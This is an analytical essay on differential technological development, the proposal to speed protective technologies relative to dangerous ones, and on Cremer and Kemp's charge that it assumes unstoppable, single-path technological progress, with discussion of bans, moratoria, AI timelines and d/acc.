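# Differential technological development and the criticism that it treats technological progress as single and unstoppable

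## What the proposal says and what the dispute is about

Differential technological development (DTD) is a proposal for lowering the risk of catastrophe by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first or soon after.

Differential technological development aims to shorten or remove the period in which a dangerous technology exists without a defence against it. For example, suppose manufacturers have a vaccine platform, a production method they can quickly adapt to a new virus, before anyone knows how to engineer a deadly pathogen. When somebody learns how, vaccine makers can respond to an attack or an accident almost at once. If the platform instead comes ten years after that knowledge, the world ends up with the same technologies but goes through ten years in which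 someone could engineer the pathogen and vaccine makers would have no platform to respond with.

Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that the term goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the concept is older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early case among the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

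### Bostrom's formulation and the restatements

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition matters a good deal for the later dispute, because it means that a future in which people survive but never get past some level of technology also counts as an existential disaster.

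He thought that the worst of these risks over the next century or two would come from technology itself, and his subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. He was particularly worried about molecular nanotechnology and biotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines atom by atom, might let someone make self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere, and he judged such a robot considerably easier to build than a defence against it. For biotechnology, he cited a real incident in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work in the open literature.

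Bostrom introduces DTD near the end of the paper, among the policy recommendations, and bases it on a pessimistic view of bans. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he writes, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. He limits this claim to a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Under those conditions some people will evade any ban. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may still work if most people obey it, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating robots could be fatal. The dangers that Bostrom cares about most are of the second kind, for which an imperfect ban is worthless.

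He argues that people can still influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology this means deploying defences before many independent powers can acquire offensive capabilities. In biotechnology it means promoting vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He calls a development neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. He also says that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are, which is a large concession because his proposal needs somebody to do the re-ordering.

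Bostrom's most striking example is superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He wanted it early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other risks. For example, it could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanorobots and an adequate defence, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. But he also says that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever it does. Without that assumption, the case for hurrying is much weaker, because people could also choose never to build it.

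Delaying dangerous technologies is still half of the 2002 paper's formula. In the preceding section, Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before defences exist. He calls for temporary but effective limits on its use, thorough monitoring, and force against states that refuse to join if persuasion fails. He also favours surveillance technology, partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. But he doubts whether a prohibition can hold completely and permanently.

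Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that the forum post *Differential technological development* quotes, he says that it matters when a technology is developed, "by whom, and in what context", and names research funding as one means of control. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed DTD in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. Ord's version is milder. He writes that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may still reduce existential risk. A funder who cannot slow any technology down can follow Ord's advice by paying for vaccine research. Both Bostrom and Ord start by conceding that prevention may be too difficult, and their critics attack that concession.

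### Who is arguing with whom

The main criticism came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, the tradition in existential risk studies that grew out of Bostrom's early papers. Most of the paper concerns ethics, definitions and democracy, but in a few paragraphs they argue that advocates of DTD seem to assume technological determinism and never explain why re-ordering technologies should be easier than banning some of them. Cremer announced the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), posted on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that funds much of this research.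 Several people with a say over grants replied that they welcomed such criticism. One commenter called the paper poorly argued and asked how it could contain no case for DTD after more than twenty people had reviewed it. Some readers suspected Cremer and Kemp of opposing economic growth or technology in general, and another reader answered that this confused two different things.

Cremer also complained in the forum post that the field had adopted DTD wholesale with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. She was largely right about the state of the literature. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) believed their preprint on differential technology development was the first academic article to attempt a comprehensive statement of the principle, twenty years after Bostrom coined the term. The thin literature is a reason for caution about the idea but doesn't prove it wrong.

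Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely beyond human choice, and shapes society accordingly. Cremer and Kemp write that it is largely derided and dismissed by scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how people and institutions shape science and technology and how these shape society in turn. The two critics are cautious in attributing the view to their opponents. The 2021 text says that the techno-utopian approach "often appears" to assume it, and the highlights of the book version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), refer to "an apparent commitment". They also say that they cannot tell whether the determinism is a description of how the world works or a wish about how it should go.

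### Three questions

The word "determinism" covers several claims in this dispute. Cremer and Kemp report that the key texts of the tradition present stopping technological progress as "either deeply difficult, undesirable, or outright impossible". Difficulty and impossibility are matters of fact, but undesirability is a value judgement that evidence about past bans cannot settle. The dispute is easier to follow when these three claims are considered separately.

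The unstoppability claim is that if a technology is feasible and useful, people will develop it whatever anyone decides. Bostrom's 2002 version is weaker, because he qualifies it with "probably" and a list of conditions. Elsewhere in the same paper, he allows that economic and technological progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us", since in many places it has stood still or gone backwards. In his later technological completion conjecture, he makes a bolder claim, at least about the long run: people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless research and development effectively cease.

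Much of the dispute depends on whether "stopped" means stopped permanently or only for a time. A ban, meaning a rule that ends a technology's development with no planned date for resuming it, might fail after forty years and still have delayed the technology by that long. A moratorium has a time limit from the start and aims only to delay. Someone who thinks that no ban lasts forever can consistently support either, particularly if other people use the time to build defences.

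The single-line claim is that technological progress has one path, which societies can only move along faster or slower. On this view, a country that gives up a technology also gives up everything further along the path and falls behind countries that carry on. If there are several paths, a society might drop one technology and do the same job with another, or go without and develop in a different direction.

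The order in which technologies arrive is partly separate from whether they arrive. A person may expect every important technology to be invented eventually and still think the order is open. Sandberg says, for example, that there is no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come before, the world would have avoided the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas. That conclusion is too confident, since someone would also have had to vaccinate people across two continents. But the example does show how much could depend on the order, even if the same technologies were all invented in the end.

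The definition of existential risk complicates the question of whether stopping some technologies is desirable. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined the potential that humanity could lose in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has come close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Permanently failing to reach that stage therefore counts as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that this groups together two very different futures, a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress. That is a fair reading of the definition, but whether the second future is a catastrophe depends on what one values.

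In the 2002 paper, Bostrom says that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil. His reason is that failing to develop a technological civilisation counts as a disaster by definition, so the claim gives no evidence about how well people would survive without new technology. It also concerns technology as a whole. Someone can accept it in full and still want to prohibit a particular weapon, or a particular line of research on viruses, for as long as prohibition works.

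Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Being able to stop a technology does not make stopping it wise, and a technology may be impossible to stop even if everybody would be better off without it. A ban that held for decades also does not prove that progress has many paths, since it may only have delayed a step that every path includes.

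## How changing the order of technologies is meant to reduce risk

Changing the order in which two technologies are developed lowers risk only if one of them reduces the danger of the other. Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg therefore base their account of DTD on how technologies interact.

### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink and colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. They divide the technologies that reduce such risks into safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

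Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is permissive action links, the code locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, took years to adopt them properly and may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little good when engineers add them late, so order matters even within a single project.

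Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and protect people against it. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to introduce quantum-safe encryption before anyone has one. Sandberg regards this as a clear case of DTD. It's also an unusually easy one, because cryptographers know what the attack will look like and can work on the defence without a quantum computer.

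Substitute technologies serve the same purpose as a dangerous technology with less risk. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccinating wild animals with a live virus that spreads from one animal to the next. This would be cheap, but a virus designed to spread is a biosecurity risk. A non-viral way of delivering the vaccine could protect the animals more safely. A good substitute also gives people much less reason to want the dangerous technology, which makes restrictions on it easier to accept.

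The categories are not sharply separated. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies, even though manufacturers build them into the car. The label matters little as long as the technology lowers the risk.

People can change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones or holding back dangerous ones. In the October 2022 preprint, the paper's abstract says it may be beneficial to delay risk-increasing technologies. It calls differential technological development (DTD) a principle of responsible innovation, an approach to research policy in which scientists and funders try to foresee and steer the effects of their work. The December 2023 revision changes "delay" to "delay or halt" and calls DTD a "consideration" instead of a principle. It also adds that DTD is no substitute for broader governance, but one way to generate options that policymakers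 should then judge on wider grounds.

The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the phrase "delay or halt" but renames the idea "risk-sensitive innovation" and lists the old name as a keyword. Halting a technology is now explicitly one of the options, which is relevant to the criticism that DTD neglects bans. But the word "halt" doesn't establish how often anyone should use that option or how it compares with the others.

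### Foresight and control over timing

Sandbrink and colleagues say that to use differential technological development, people must be able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find both "sometimes viable".

Past attempts to predict the effects of technologies are not encouraging, and Sandberg gives two examples. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors could not recognise stealth technology.

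He answers that foresight is easier in some cases than in others. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so they could foresee how destructive a nuclear bomb would be long before they built one. In gain-of-function research, scientists deliberately make pathogens more transmissible or otherwise more dangerous, so the risk of an accident is obvious. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves steadily. As DNA sequencing gets exponentially cheaper, one can predict that keeping a genome private will become nearly impossible.

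When a technology spreads slowly, people have time to observe its effects and respond, as they did with cars. However, slow spread doesn't help if the first accident could be a catastrophe, and Bostrom devised differential technological development for technologies of that kind.

Nielsen is more doubtful that protective technologies can be told apart from dangerous ones. Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, a seemingly defensive shield against long-range missiles, argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that this might provoke its rival into acting early. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but he reports that thoughtful people disagree about brain-computer interfaces, with some calling them "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive.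 He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep re-examining what counts as DTD.

*Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the preprint, raises a related worry that a country with good defences might develop dangerous technologies more aggressively because it would suffer less from the consequences. If so, funding a defence could increase the risk to everyone who lacks it.

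The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg thinks they are bad models because arms races drove them and they took up a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He and his co-authors prefer the example of low-emission energy, which governments promoted as a substitute for fossil fuels.

Sandberg also argues that funding is more likely to speed up a protective technology if few people have worked on the problem, if researchers can improve an existing technical core instead of inventing new tools, and if the technology acts directly on the cause of the danger. Screening of DNA orders fits these conditions fairly well. Companies that make DNA to order can already compare a customer's request with a list of known pathogens, and better screening would catch dangerous sequences that are not on the list.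 Screening also acts at the point where an attacker would obtain the material. A single funder can pay for this research even if every other funder wrongly thinks it useless.

Delaying a technology usually requires more people to cooperate than speeding one up. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, concede that delay may be difficult unless one actor, or a few that coordinate, leads the technology's development. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks another producer could eventually match the machines, but that this might take well over a decade. A delay of that length could give others time to develop a defence.

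### A model of the gap

A small model with arbitrary numbers can illustrate roughly how much a given change in timing is worth. None of these authors uses this model.

Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives and that protection arrives g years later. In each year of this gap the world faces a hazard h of catastrophe, and protection then brings the hazard down to zero. If h is constant, the chance of getting through the gap is exp(−h·g), so the chance of catastrophe is

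1 − exp(−h·g).

If the hazard is 0.04, or roughly 4% a year, and the gap is five years, h·g is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18.1%. The table shows how changing one or both dates affects this chance.

| Change | Gap | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 years | 18.1% |
| Protection three years sooner | 2 years | 7.7% |
| Danger three years later | 2 years | 7.7% |
| Both three years sooner | 5 years | 18.1% |
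| Danger at least five years later | none | 0% |
| Danger halted for good | none | 0% |

Developing a protective technology three years earlier shortens the gap between a danger and the protection against it as much as delaying the danger by three years. Bringing both forward by three years leaves the gap unchanged. The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano, who makes a similar point about progress in general. He says that if the world of 1900 had magically replaced the world of 1800, people in the nineteenth century would have lived better, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. A participant in *why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, similarly argues that earlier seat belts would have saved lives, but that this doesn't mean every invention should come as fast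 as possible.

If all research permanently ran twice as fast, instead of only starting earlier, protection would follow the danger after two and a half years rather than five. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 9.5%, provided that the yearly hazard stayed the same. This is a case for general acceleration that the fourth row of the table does not cover.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives another argument for the same conclusion. Turning a discovery into working technology takes a long time and, at the frontier, large teams of specialists. The technology becomes cheap only later. If defenders mostly work at the frontier while attackers wait for cheap techniques, faster science lengthens the defenders' lead. That assumption is plausible for terrorists with little money, but much less so for states, which can also build weapons at the frontier.

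In this model, DTD assumes only that people can move one date relative to the other. If the same research produces both technologies, the dates may move together, and then the effort achieves nothing. No row of the table requires the dangerous technology to arrive eventually, and the unstoppability claim removes only the last row. A successful ban is the limiting case of DTD, in which people delay the dangerous technology indefinitely. Anyone who rejects the unstoppability claim can keep the whole table, but then has to ask which rows people could bring about and what they would have to give up to do so.

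Two assumptions in the example make the remaining risk look small. The first is that the hazard is modest. With a hazard of 0.5 a year, a five-year gap gives a 92% chance of catastrophe. Cutting the gap to two years would lower this to 63%, a bigger improvement than in the table, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not. To keep the risk from such a dangerous technology reasonably low, people would have to develop the protection first or never develop the technology.

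The second assumption is that protection works perfectly. Suppose instead that it removes only nine tenths of the hazard over the 55 years after the danger arrives. Five years at 4% and fifty years at 0.4% contribute equally, and together they give a 33.0% chance of catastrophe. Protection three years sooner lowers this to 25.3%, which is a smaller improvement than before and leaves a lot of risk that no change in order will remove. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a reason to take this problem seriously. If governments regulated advanced AI only lightly and relied on defences instead, defenders would need sufficiently effective technology in every relevant domain, which the report calls "a very strong requirement". It still considers some defences worth having, such as monitoring DNA synthesis, which could reduce some biological risks at little cost.

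Risk also depends on how widely people use the dangerous technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a formal model in which a harmful technology can become harmless, but wider use may slow that change and never speeds it up. Limiting use gives regulators time to learn whether the technology is harmful and makes any harm easier to mitigate. The best policy in this model is a limit that regulators adjust as they learn. Regulators can therefore allow a technology but restrict how fast its use grows, an option the table leaves out.

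### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

In the gap model, danger accumulates with every year of exposure. Bostrom calls this a state risk because it comes from being in a vulnerable state. The risk of a large asteroid striking the Earth is one example. He contrasts it with a step risk, which people incur once, at a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Any damage from that transition would come during it or soon after, and a superintelligence that turned out well might remove many of the remaining dangers.

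This distinction means that delay can add risk as well as reduce it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that if somebody had built superintelligence in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been about 50%, and that each further year of alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to pursue beneficial goals, would lower this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore reduce the risk from superintelligence by about one point, but it would also leave the world exposed for another year to every other existential risk that a safe superintelligence could have removed.

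If natural disasters were the only other risk, delay would clearly be worthwhile. McAleese cites Ord's estimate that all natural existential risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, which is negligible beside one percentage point. He estimates that delay stops being worthwhile only when the other risks exceed about 1% a year, a rate that would add up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

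McAleese compares the two risks by subtraction, but multiplying the chances of survival makes the case for delay stronger. If waiting a year raises the chance of surviving the transition from 50% to 51%, the delay breaks even when the risk of catastrophe during that year is nearly 2%. But the conclusion depends heavily on how well people use the time. If a year of research raises the chance of surviving the transition by only a tenth of a point, the break-even risk falls to about 0.2% a year, or 18% a century, and someone sufficiently worried about engineered pandemics might believe the risk is that high.

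Delay can also raise the step risk. McAleese mentions a hardware overhang, in which computing power keeps growing while people hold back the AI systems that could use it. Whoever eventually builds those systems may then make a larger and more sudden jump in AI capability.

Bostrom argued early on for getting superintelligence soon because he expected it to shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous nanorobots and a defence against them. Nielsen objects that this is not obvious, since getting superintelligence early makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, although he finds it increasingly plausible that using superintelligence for protection will be essential. Sandberg reports that the resulting recommendation is a cautious but speedy approach to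 AI, and that researchers still dispute it.

### Differential intellectual progress and d/acc

Some writers have applied the same reasoning to knowledge in general. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), proposed differential intellectual progress, which means prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, they wanted safety research to outpace capabilities research. Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), suspected that faster technology was harmful on the whole, with many exceptions, and favoured social science, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate.

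Sandbrink and colleagues considered "differential progress" as a name for their own proposal, and they saw merit in counting methods and principles of institutional design as technologies. This broader version avoids one of Nielsen's complaints, that DTD assumes the cure for technology is more technology and so shifts power towards the people who make it. It would count a treaty organisation that learns how to inspect laboratories as protective, which a narrow reading of DTD would not. However, it is even harder to say how much sooner an advance such as better philosophy would arrive, or which catastrophe it would prevent.

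Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition to differential technological development in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his version d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He restated the idea in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), arguing that people should speed up technologies that improve defence more than the capacity for harm, and should prefer technologies that spread power to ones that concentrate it in an elite that decides for everyone. He compares the kind of defence he wants to democratic Switzerland, and contrasts it with the lords and castles of medieval feudalism.

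A technology can pass the first of these tests but fail the second. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies includes surveillance, but most forms of surveillance would conflict with d/acc because they give so much power to whoever does the watching. Nielsen also expects surveillance to increase risk by default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* keeps it as a possible defence but raises the question of how designers could limit abuse and loss of privacy.

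Despite its name, d/acc includes a way of slowing AI down. ChainCatcher (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin's second essay makes two main proposals for AI safety. The first is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and the second is a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, which could cut global computing power by 90 to 99%. Such a pause would slow almost all large-scale AI work, so it is a way of delaying the danger rather than speeding up protection. It is also in tension with d/acc's preference for dispersed power, because somebody has to control the pause.

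### What people fund under this reasoning

Practical work under the d/acc label is recent. Buterin's list of first-year developments by January 2025 includes progress on open-source vaccines and growing appreciation of clean indoor air, which reduces the spread of any airborne disease, natural or engineered. He also includes Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, and the use in government identity systems of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact without revealing anything else. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found startups, has a programme called def/acc for founders who want to build defensive technology. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted the programme alongside an interview with Buterin.

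Buterin's examples show that people are building protective technologies, but they are weak evidence that DTD works. Showing that a programme shortened the gap between a danger and the protection against it would require estimating when the danger will arrive and when the protection would have arrived without the programme. Clean indoor air would reduce ordinary respiratory disease even if both estimates were wrong. A vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has yet made has no such benefit in the meantime, so its value depends much more on whether it arrives before the pathogen does.

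## The argument that the proposal assumes determinism

Changing the order in which two technologies arrive can reduce risk whether or not the dangerous one is inevitable. Cremer and Kemp argue that people who recommend differential technological development usually assume that the dangerous technology will arrive, and that this is why they say so little about bans.

### The techno-utopian approach

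The two critics target a tradition rather than a single author, the techno-utopian approach, which they say rests on three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, the view that it is worth exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, such as far longer lives or minds that run on computers. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that people should seek the greatest total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when. The third is strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Someone who holds all three may well conclude that a technologically mature future full of happy beings is so valuable that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe.

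Cremer and Kemp call this approach an ideal type, a simplified picture of features that many texts share to different degrees. They compare it to capitalism, which can be discussed in general even though it varies between countries. They trace the approach to Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013, and also find it in popular books such as Ord's *The Precipice*. They acknowledge that not every publication supports every element. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the charge of determinism harder to check, because the views behind the charge can come from different authors, none of whom has to hold them all.

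### The argument step by step

The argument appears in a few paragraphs, some on models of risk and the others on the dangers of trying to reduce risk. Together, they give roughly the following steps.

1. The leading authors treat dangerous technologies as hazards that progress produces almost by itself. They rarely examine who builds a technology and why.
2. They therefore set aside the option of stopping a technology, as very difficult, undesirable or impossible.
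3. If nobody can stop dangerous technologies, people can still influence which technologies come first. DTD is the option that remains.
4. Nobody has shown that DTD is more feasible or more effective than bans and moratoriums.
5. Researchers who expect the hazards to arrive anyway pay too little attention to the political and economic causes of risk, and to how exposed people are.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and he and others attribute nearly all of the risk to human activity, especially new technology. Cremer and Kemp begin their criticism by asking why, if this is right, researchers so rarely consider how to stop dangerous developments.

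The fourth step is a complaint about missing evidence, and it would hold without the other steps, even if nobody in the field were a determinist. Cremer and Kemp say that three views lead to the same neglect of bans: determinism itself, the theory that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies, and the opinion that trying to control technology is a poor use of resources. They allow that the last view may be "hard-nosed pragmatism", but say that without a compelling analysis behind it, it looks identical to determinism in practice.

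A pragmatist and a technological determinist can make similar recommendations, but different evidence would change their minds. A pragmatist who saw a ban that worked and required few resources would have to reconsider, whereas a determinist, who thinks that technology follows its own logic, could dismiss the same ban as a delay.

The third step leaves out the half of the proposal that concerns slowing technologies down. Cremer and Kemp first describe DTD correctly, as speeding up some technologies and slowing others. Later they describe it as developing protective technologies first, "before proceeding to riskier options", which implies that the risky technology always follows. Bostrom's formulation has included slowing dangerous technologies since 2002, and a delay has the same effect as a ban while it lasts.

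The fifth step draws on disaster research, where experts divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, the people who live near the fault are exposed, and weak buildings make them vulnerable. The response can save lives or do further damage. Cremer and Kemp complain that existential risk researchers mostly list hazards and treat them as the whole risk. Ord, for instance, concentrates on supervolcanoes, although a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it disrupted critical infrastructure and the failures spread.

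They suggest that determinism explains this habit, since reducing people's exposure to a technology may seem pointless if it is coming anyway. This explanation is weak. Engineers strengthen buildings because nobody can stop earthquakes. Similarly, someone convinced that engineered pathogens are coming has more reason to reduce exposure and vulnerability, and supporters of DTD do promote clean indoor air and vaccines.

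The complaint about political and economic causes is stronger. A researcher who thinks of new technologies as being like earthquakes, from which nobody profits, may never ask who profits from the technologies. Cremer and Kemp say that the main creators of these hazards are often military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. An agreement that ended an arms race would address such a cause, but it would not be a protective technology in the usual sense.

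Bostrom did recommend peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper, and he wanted states to move gradually towards a shared security system that could prevent arms races. But he gave these ideas only a few sentences, and said that the question of which policies might bring about such a system was beyond the scope of his paper.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Cremer and Kemp distinguish two kinds of determinism and say it is unclear which one they are dealing with. Descriptive determinism is the belief that people cannot stop technological progress. Prescriptive determinism is the belief that they should not, because stopping would keep them from reaching technological maturity, which is the goal.

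The second name is awkward, since telling people not to stop something makes sense only if they could stop it. The charge is easier to understand as a suspicion about motives. Someone who badly wants a technology may find it easy to believe it is inevitable, and may not check carefully whether it is.

The usual definition of existential risk gives this suspicion some support. Because it counts permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe, the critics say, the tradition seems to trap humanity between stagnation and developing technologies so dangerous that only pervasive surveillance would keep everyone safe. Ord warns of "desired dystopias", bad futures that people choose because ideology or manipulation has corrupted their judgement, such as a society that completely renounces further technological progress. He also says that ceasing all further development would ensure that natural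 risks destroyed humanity.

Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that humanity could not protect itself with current technologies and redirected resources. They also ask why people could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without "indulging in the entire range of dangerous inventions". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all progress must continue. But Ord's remarks are about giving up all further progress, so they don't show that he would object to giving up one technology. A supporter of DTD could also accept in full the critics' suggestion to develop the asteroid defences and leave the dangerous inventions alone.

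Some people defend DTD on openly prescriptive grounds. In an online discussion of Ord's version, one participant wrote that Ord had given the wrong reason for speeding up safety. The participant argued that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely instead of preventing them. This is a judgement about risks and benefits, and it doesn't assume determinism. A long list of successful bans would not refute it, because the participant never said that bans fail.

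### Bans in biology and in AI

The main evidence for the prescriptive reading is in a note by Cremer and Kemp. Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. They write that he acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help, yet recommends research on aligned AI instead of a moratorium or democratic control. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report for British policymakers that Ord co-wrote, makes similar recommendations. But Cremer and Kemp observe that researchers in the same field are often willing to stop or delay work that could create biological risks.

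The note considers two explanations for the difference in how researchers treat biology and AI. Bans may be more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp have yet to see a convincing argument for this. Or researchers may want AI because it is central to the techno-utopian vision of the future, while nobody's vision of the future depends on gain-of-function experiments. They think the difference in treatment points to the second explanation.

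They reach this conclusion too quickly, because Bostrom had already given a possible reason for the difference. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of technologies with large commercial potential. AI has enormous commercial potential, while making a pathogen more transmissible has very little. Sandberg likewise finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology. He cites the "immense desirability of AI" when arguing that making it safe is the most plausible way to avoid the risk.

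The observation in the note could reflect either what researchers want or what they think is feasible, and the two are hard to separate. The more people want a technology, the harder it is to ban, and most of the companies and governments that want AI have no particular interest in a transhumanist future. A researcher who wished that nobody would build AI could still think a ban on it less realistic than a ban on certain virus experiments.

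The observation is also less general than it sounds. The note's one biological example is gain-of-function research, and it cites nobody in the field who wants to stop such research. Sandberg treats the two fields much alike. For gain-of-function research, he proposes work on universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens, safeguards such as weak points deliberately built into the organism, and proper containment, rather than a ban.

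Bostrom's 2002 paper fits the critics' description better. He wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible and to get superintelligence early. But a weapon is a poor comparison for a technology with thousands of peaceful uses. The nanotechnological assembler is a closer match, since it too could make almost anything. Bostrom was prepared to restrict it by force, but only until defences were ready, so he evidently expected people to use it eventually. A fairer test would compare researchers' recommendations for equally dangerous and equally profitable technologies, some central to the techno-utopian vision and some not.

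Cremer and Kemp also object that advice about a safe order of development could bring the hazard closer, whatever anyone's motives. People often give aligned AI as their example of a protective technology to develop first, but developing it means developing advanced AI, which Ord ranks as the greatest danger. Cremer and Kemp call this a response risk, a danger created by an attempt to reduce danger. The objection is strong against plans to build a powerful system quickly and use it as protection. It is weaker against research that only makes existing systems safer, although such research may also help companies build the next system.

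### Whether the world is already locked in

Writers on existential risk worry about lock-in, in which some feature of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes permanent. Cremer and Kemp find it ironic that the same writers seem calm about technology. They argue that if the world has to develop dangerous technologies whatever anyone decides, it is already locked in.

This works well against the strong form of the unstoppability claim. Anyone who believes that nobody can stop a technology that might kill everyone believes that humanity has lost control of perhaps its most important decision, and ought to look for ways to regain that control. Sandberg comes close to this position when he says that the threat from world-ending technologies is a good reason to try, through coordinated activity, to keep Bostrom's technological completion conjecture from coming true. His recommendation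 suggests that he doesn't think the matter is settled.

The remark has less force against the conjecture itself. Bostrom sets out the conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies come, on laws and culture, and on chance. So a world that is bound to learn how to make a weapon may still be free not to make it. But this freedom gives little protection if a small group could make the weapon cheaply and a single use would be catastrophic, and those are the cases that worried Bostrom most in 2002.

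### How well the charge fits each author

Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research and development "do not effectively cease", and Cremer and Kemp include this condition when they report the conjecture. They do not mention that, in the same essay, Bostrom says one can recognise how much technology matters without accepting any strong form of technological determinism. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time and place, or not at all, and that there may be points where technology could develop in either of two directions with quite different results. These views are hard to reconcile with a belief in near-autonomous progress along a single line.

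Bostrom also says that a reader could find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true, and could then look for exceptions. It would be false, for example, if people never developed the only possible technology that could provide some important capability, even though research in general continued. A permanently successful ban could produce that result.

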